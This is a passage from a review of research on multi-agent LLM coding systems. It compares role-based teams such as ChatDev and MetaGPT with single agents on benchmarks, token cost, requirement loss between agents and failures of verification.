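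On 100 introductory problems from APPS, Claude's score rose from 45 to 57 and GPT-4o mini's from 29 to 45. On 100 competition problems, Claude's rose from 33 to 41. Claude did worse when debating a copy of itself than when debating the weaker GPT-4o mini, which supports the idea that different models catch different mistakes.

There are reasons to discount these gains. The system used half of the benchmark's tests to decide when to stop and which version to keep, and the paper reports the best of several runs for each method. On the introductory problems, a simpler method in which Claude refined its own work also scored 57. Measured by tests passed on those problems, a little over half of Claude's improvement came from the sample tests, before the rivals had exchanged any inputs.

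## Do separate roles help, or would one agent do as well?

A team differs from a single agent in three ways. Each member has its own role instructions, each has its own context, and the added members do extra work, such as planning, checking and rewriting. Most experiments change all three at once.

Suppose a model has just written `second` with the faulty call to `set`. Adding "You are now a tester" to the same conversation changes only the wording of the prompt. Starting a new conversation with just the requirement and the code also changes the context, because the model no longer sees the reasoning that made `set` look right. In both cases the model reviews the program again, which uses more tokens and might help whatever role the prompt gives it.

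*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) takes up an argument by Ao and colleagues that most comparisons of agent teams can't separate these effects. If the team also has more tools, more retrieved text or a longer transcript, its advantage may come from the added information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried a stricter comparison on prediction markets, keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same across five ways of organising the agents, although total computation still varied. With 100 questions, none of the differences between pairs of designs was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

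### Adding roles to the original team

Dong and colleagues measured what each role contributed when GPT-3.5 saw only the task description. They also tried pair programming, in which a "driver" works with an "observer". The task counts below follow from the percentages:

| Team | HumanEval | Tasks solved out of 164 | HumanEval-ET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 45.1 | 74 | 35.3 |
| Coder and analyst | 54.9 | 90 | 45.2 |
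| Coder and tester | 56.8 | 93 | 45.2 |
| Driver and observer | 57.4 | 94 | 44.6 |
| Analyst, coder and tester | 63.5 | 104 | 51.9 |

The analyst alone added 16 solved tasks, the tester alone added 19, and the two together added 30, so they seem to have helped mostly with different tasks. This is the best evidence for the original division of labour, though the tester's gain nearly vanished when the prompt also contained the signature and examples.

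The driver and observer did about as well as the coder and tester, which suggests that the job titles don't matter much. A second agent that looks at the code seems to help under either name.

Another experiment tested the role wording more directly. Dong and colleagues kept the analysis, coding and testing stages but deleted the role-playing from the instructions. They left out four tasks that they had used as examples for a third version, so these scores cover 160 tasks:

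| Instructions | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions for each stage | 60.0 | 47.5 |
| Four worked examples for each stage | 58.1 | 47.5 |
| Role instructions | 64.4 | 51.9 |

Removing the role wording lowered the team's HumanEval score by seven tasks. A lone coder scored about 45, so the team kept roughly three quarters of its gain over a lone coder without the role-playing. Seven tasks is also not a large difference for a single run, given how much a small change to a prompt can move these scores.

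Dong and colleagues suggest that assigning a role narrows the model's answers to those that fit that role. This is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish this effect from other effects of changing the prompt.

The worked examples made the prompts about 14 times as long and gave the lowest HumanEval score, so a longer prompt doesn't help by itself. The example test reports also contained false claims, which may have contributed to the low score.

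None of these experiments gave the versions equal numbers of tokens. Dong and colleagues measured token use and found it moderate compared with other prompting methods, but they didn't give the lone coder the same number of tokens. Their closest control was the single model they repeatedly told to improve its code. A single agent told to plan, write and then check its code would be a fairer comparison.

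### What ChatDev and MetaGPT lose without roles

The effect of roles looks much larger in ChatDev. Qian and colleagues deleted the roles from all agents' system prompts and kept the rest of the process:

| Measure | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| Programs without placeholder code | 56% | 54% |
| Programs that run | 88% | 58% |
| Similarity between request and code | 0.802 | 0.739 |
| Overall quality | 0.395 | 0.221 |

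The overall score is the product of the other three, and it fell mostly because programs wouldn't run. No measure checks whether a program does what the user asked. The similarity score compares numerical representations of the request and the code, so a program can score well by being about the right subject.

The role descriptions also contained more than job titles. The programmer's description included an instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, and without that description the programmer wrote command-line programs. The reviewer's described a careful reviewer who looks for bugs, and without it the reviewer gave general comments that led to few changes. A designer could put "write a graphical interface" and "look for bugs" into a prompt without assigning a role. The experiment therefore shows that removing this text did harm, but it doesn't show that the role-playing part was necessary.

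Hong and colleagues removed whole agents from MetaGPT instead. People again rated the programs from 1 to 4 and counted the corrections they needed:

| Agents | Cost | Corrections | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer and product manager | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager and architect | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager and project manager | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
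| All four | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The trend is clear, but it rests on two tasks, so a rating of 2.5 could mean that one program got a 2 and the other a 3. The full team also cost 51% more than the lone engineer, and Hong and colleagues didn't try spending that money on a single agent. An engineer told to write the requirements, the file list and the task list before coding might have gained much of the same benefit.

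Extra tokens don't guarantee a better program, though. In the ChatDev paper's comparison, GPT-Engineer, a single agent, used about 7,000 tokens per program and scored 0.142 for quality. MetaGPT used about 29,000 and scored 0.152, while ChatDev used about 23,000 and scored 0.395. How a team uses its tokens evidently matters, at least on this measure.

### One agent playing every part

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, kept the role prompts and the sequence of steps but used one model in a single conversation. When a team would pass the work to its next member, the script appends that member's role prompt to the conversation, and the same model continues.

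Their argument for why this should work is short. At step t, a team whose members all use the model b produces its next message from the distribution

b(· | p_t, h_(t−1))

where p_t is the current member's role prompt and h_(t−1) is the history it sees. A single agent that receives the same prompt and history draws from the same distribution. If the tools give the same result each time and the choice of the next member depends only on the visible history, the two produce the same transcripts on average. With identical random choices, they produce exactly the same ones.

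This is nearly true by definition, since team members are just calls to the same model with different text. But it holds only if each member sees the same history as the single agent. AgentCoder's test designer, for example, never sees the program, but in a merged conversation it would. The argument therefore doesn't cover teams that hide information on purpose. The working version also adds each role prompt at the end as a user message, so its input differs slightly from the team's even when the histories match.

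Merging the contexts does save computation. A model can store its intermediate results for text it has already read, in what engineers call a KV cache. If L_t is the length of the text visible at step t, ΔL_t the part added since the previous step, and g_t the cost of writing the new message, the costs are proportional to:

- separate agents without a shared cache: Σ (L_t + g_t)
- one agent with a cache: Σ (ΔL_t + g_t)

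Suppose a task starts with 1,000 tokens and each of the next four steps adds 500. If separate agents each read everything so far, they process 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 + 2,500 + 3,000 = 10,000 tokens in total. A single agent processes each token once, for a total of 3,000. Both setups write the same number of tokens.

Xu and colleagues tested this on several benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP, mainly with GPT-4o-mini, and report that the single agent matched the teams at lower cost. The teams came from programs that search automatically for a good sequence of steps, so the result doesn't directly cover ChatDev or MetaGPT. It is still the cleanest evidence here on separate contexts, because the single agent kept the same roles and steps. Separate contexts apparently added little when there was no particular reason to keep the agents apart.

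### Requirements lost between agents

Separate contexts can also do harm, because each agent depends on what the others pass on. *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 46 web applications, such as calculators and small games. The applications have 244 detailed requirements in total, and 703 hidden tests that click, type and drag in a browser as a user would. A requirement counts as met only if the program passes every test for it.

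The table gives the percentage of requirements met, averaged over three runs, and the cost per project with GPT-4o:

| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen 70B | Qwen 7B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 48.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 22.4 | $0.016 |
| GPT-Engineer | 53.8 | 50.8 | 42.1 | 24.0 | $0.020 |
| Analyst, coder and tester | 49.0 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 20.7 | $0.016 |
| ChatDev | 44.7 | 42.7 | 43.2 | 11.0 | $0.195 |
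| MetaGPT | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | $0.095 |

Liu and colleagues also tested two other models and another team. Either the plain model or GPT-Engineer came first with five of the six models. ChatDev came first with Qwen 70B, about one point ahead of GPT-Engineer. With GPT-4o, ChatDev cost nearly ten times as much as GPT-Engineer and met fewer requirements.

This reverses the result in the ChatDev paper, where ChatDev easily beat GPT-Engineer. The models, tasks and measures all differ. The ChatDev paper mostly scored programs on whether they ran and had no gaps, while E2EDev checks what they do. ChatDev's smoke test helps with the ChatDev paper's measure, but it may have had few error messages to use on E2EDev, since it relies on Python's and web applications run largely on JavaScript.

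The original team of analyst, coder and tester also had little chance to show what its tester could do, because it apparently made at most three model calls per project. Three calls are enough for a plan, a program and a test report, but leave none for a repair.

Four experts examined 360 of the generated projects to find out what went wrong. ChatDev and the plain model left out the most requirements. The plain model had no requirement analysis. In ChatDev, one agent analyses the requirements, but the analysis doesn't reach the programmer, who receives only general guidance from the agent playing an executive.

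The experts also found the most errors of detail in the projects by the analyst, coder and tester, and the fewest in the plain model's. Some of that difference may be misleading, because a missing feature can't have a wrong detail. But Liu and colleagues also saw details gradually get lost as requirements passed through several agents. For example, if a calculator must display "Error" after a division by zero until the next key press, an analyst might write only "support division" in the plan, and a coder who follows the plan could leave out the rest. Repeating the original requirements in later prompts helped somewhat.

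MetaGPT had the worst handovers between roles. Its product manager often rewrote or shortened the requirements, although it was instructed to restate them, and its programmer sometimes ignored the architect's list of files. Hong and colleagues had introduced formal documents to avoid such distortion.

MetaGPT's near-zero scores probably overstate how bad its programs were. The E2EDev tests find buttons and text fields by special identifiers given in the requirements. If the product manager dropped an identifier, the test would fail even when the button worked. On HumanEval, nearly 30% of MetaGPT's programs with GPT-4o had the wrong function name, which can also make an otherwise correct program fail.

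Teams that planned by identifying the main parts of an application before coding did misunderstand fewer requirements than the plain model. GPT-Engineer gets some of this benefit without a team, because its prompt tells the model to think step by step before coding. That may be why GPT-Engineer beat the plain model with five of the six models.

### How teams fail to check their work

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures across seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Six experts read transcripts of the agents' conversations, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and developed failure categories as they read instead of starting with a fixed list. They revised the definitions until different readers mostly assigned the same labels. A language model then applied the categories to more than 1,600 transcripts.

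The result is a list of 14 types of failure in three groups. One group covers the design of the system, such as unclear roles or agents that don't know when to stop. Another covers misunderstandings between agents, and the last covers checking. Failures of checking made up 23.5% of the total:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The team stopped too early | 6.2% |
| It checked nothing, or not enough | 8.2% |
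| It checked, but got the check wrong | 9.1% |

More than three quarters of the failures were therefore of other kinds, and a better tester wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. But the shares can't be used to work out how many more programs would have worked with a better tester, because one run can contain several failures, and a good final check can catch a mistake that began with a misunderstood requirement.

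In one example, ChatDev had to write a chess game. The verification agent checked that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess, so it missed bugs that made the game unplayable.

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev. Clearer role prompts, which among other things let only the senior agent in a pair end a conversation, raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. The rate reached 40.6% in another version, where the agents went back over their work until the CTO agent confirmed that they had dealt with the review comments. The percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 solved tasks out of 32, so the gains are only a few tasks each. The second repair also allowed more rounds, and the extra computation may explain part of its benefit.

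The taxonomy shows what goes wrong in teams of agents, but not how much of it a single agent would avoid. A single agent can't misunderstand another agent, but it can still repeat a finished step, ignore part of the task or stop too early.

### One reviewer or eighteen

Code review seems well suited to multiple agents because a reviewer has to consider many kinds of problem. Hydra Reviewer uses 18 agents, each reviewing one aspect of quality, such as performance, naming or security. Another model combines their comments. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) compared Hydra Reviewer with a single agent whose prompt merges all 18 sets of instructions.

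They also built a team and a single agent that can call tools, for instance to predict defects or look up related code. The single agent had all the tools. In the team, each agent had the tools for looking up code but only one specialised tool, and decided for itself when to hand over to a colleague. All four systems used GPT-4o-mini to review 328 changes to Java code:

| | Hydra Reviewer | One merged prompt | Team with tools | One agent with tools |
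|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate comments | 48.6% | 55.8% | 74.9% | 63.6% |
| At least partly accurate | 69.6% | 71.2% | 85.9% | 89.3% |
| Comments that request an improvement | 89.3% | 94.7% | 79.6% | 97.8% |
| Tokens per review | 47,222 | 1,610 | 35,031 | 3,667 |

The merged prompt did better than the Hydra Reviewer team on every measure in the table, with about a twenty-ninth of the tokens. Results were more mixed between the systems with tools. The team's comments were fully accurate more often than the single agent's, by 11 percentage points, but a fifth of the team's comments didn't request any useful change. Li and colleagues call the single agent "slightly" less accurate, which plays down the gap. If a wrong comment could lead a coder to break a working program, the team's higher accuracy might justify its token use.

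Li and colleagues also had the systems revise the code based on human reviewers' comments. Language models then counted the remaining problems in 18 categories. The merged prompt left fewer problems than Hydra Reviewer in 14 categories. But Hydra Reviewer did a little better on syntax (0.62 problems per change against 0.77) and the correctness of the code's logic (0.76 against 0.82), the two categories closest to what a tester checks.

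Other language models judged nearly all of these results, and nobody ran tests on the revised code. The judges' counts agreed only moderately with those of two human developers, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.68. The study is good evidence that 18 specialists don't necessarily write better reviews than one generalist, but it is weaker evidence about which system produces working programs.

### When a separate agent is worth having

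The strongest reason to use a separate agent is to keep information from it, as AgentCoder does with its test designer. A developer can get the same benefit without a team of agents by opening a fresh conversation that contains only the requirement. The role's title probably matters little.

Another reason to keep roles separate is that they can use different models, since a single model playing every role can't reproduce a second model's judgment. In DebateCoder, Claude gained more from being paired with a different, weaker model than with a copy of itself. But mixing models doesn't always help. In a small trial by Xu and colleagues, a single agent matched an automatically designed team that combined GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

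An agent may also help if it does work that no other agent was assigned, like the security review in MACGen or the library tests in CodeTeam. A single agent with the same instructions and tools might do that work too, but the experiments on those two teams didn't include such an agent.

McAndrews concluded in *Feedback Over Form* that, for small models, feedback from running the code matters more than the pipeline's layout. This fits the results on larger models. Claude Code and Codex can run tests without a separate tester agent, so the need to run tests isn't a reason to use multiple agents.

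The benefit of separate roles also depends on the model's strength, though stronger models don't always gain more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the original team and ChatDev both improved on the plain model with Qwen 70B. With Qwen 7B, both did worse than the plain model, with ChatDev meeting only half as many requirements. The smaller model presumably struggled to follow the roles and keep track of the conversation. With GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the original team gained less than a point, perhaps because these models needed less help with planning. Li and colleagues cite a similar finding from reasoning tasks, where discussion among agents helped mainly when the single agent had a weak prompt.

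For a short function, one agent that can run tests is a sensible starting point. If no tests are supplied, the best-supported addition is a second agent that writes them from the requirement alone. A larger project may also need several agents because the work doesn't fit into one context or because parts of it can be done in parallel. Each agent should receive the original requirements, since a summary can leave out a detail that a hidden test checks.
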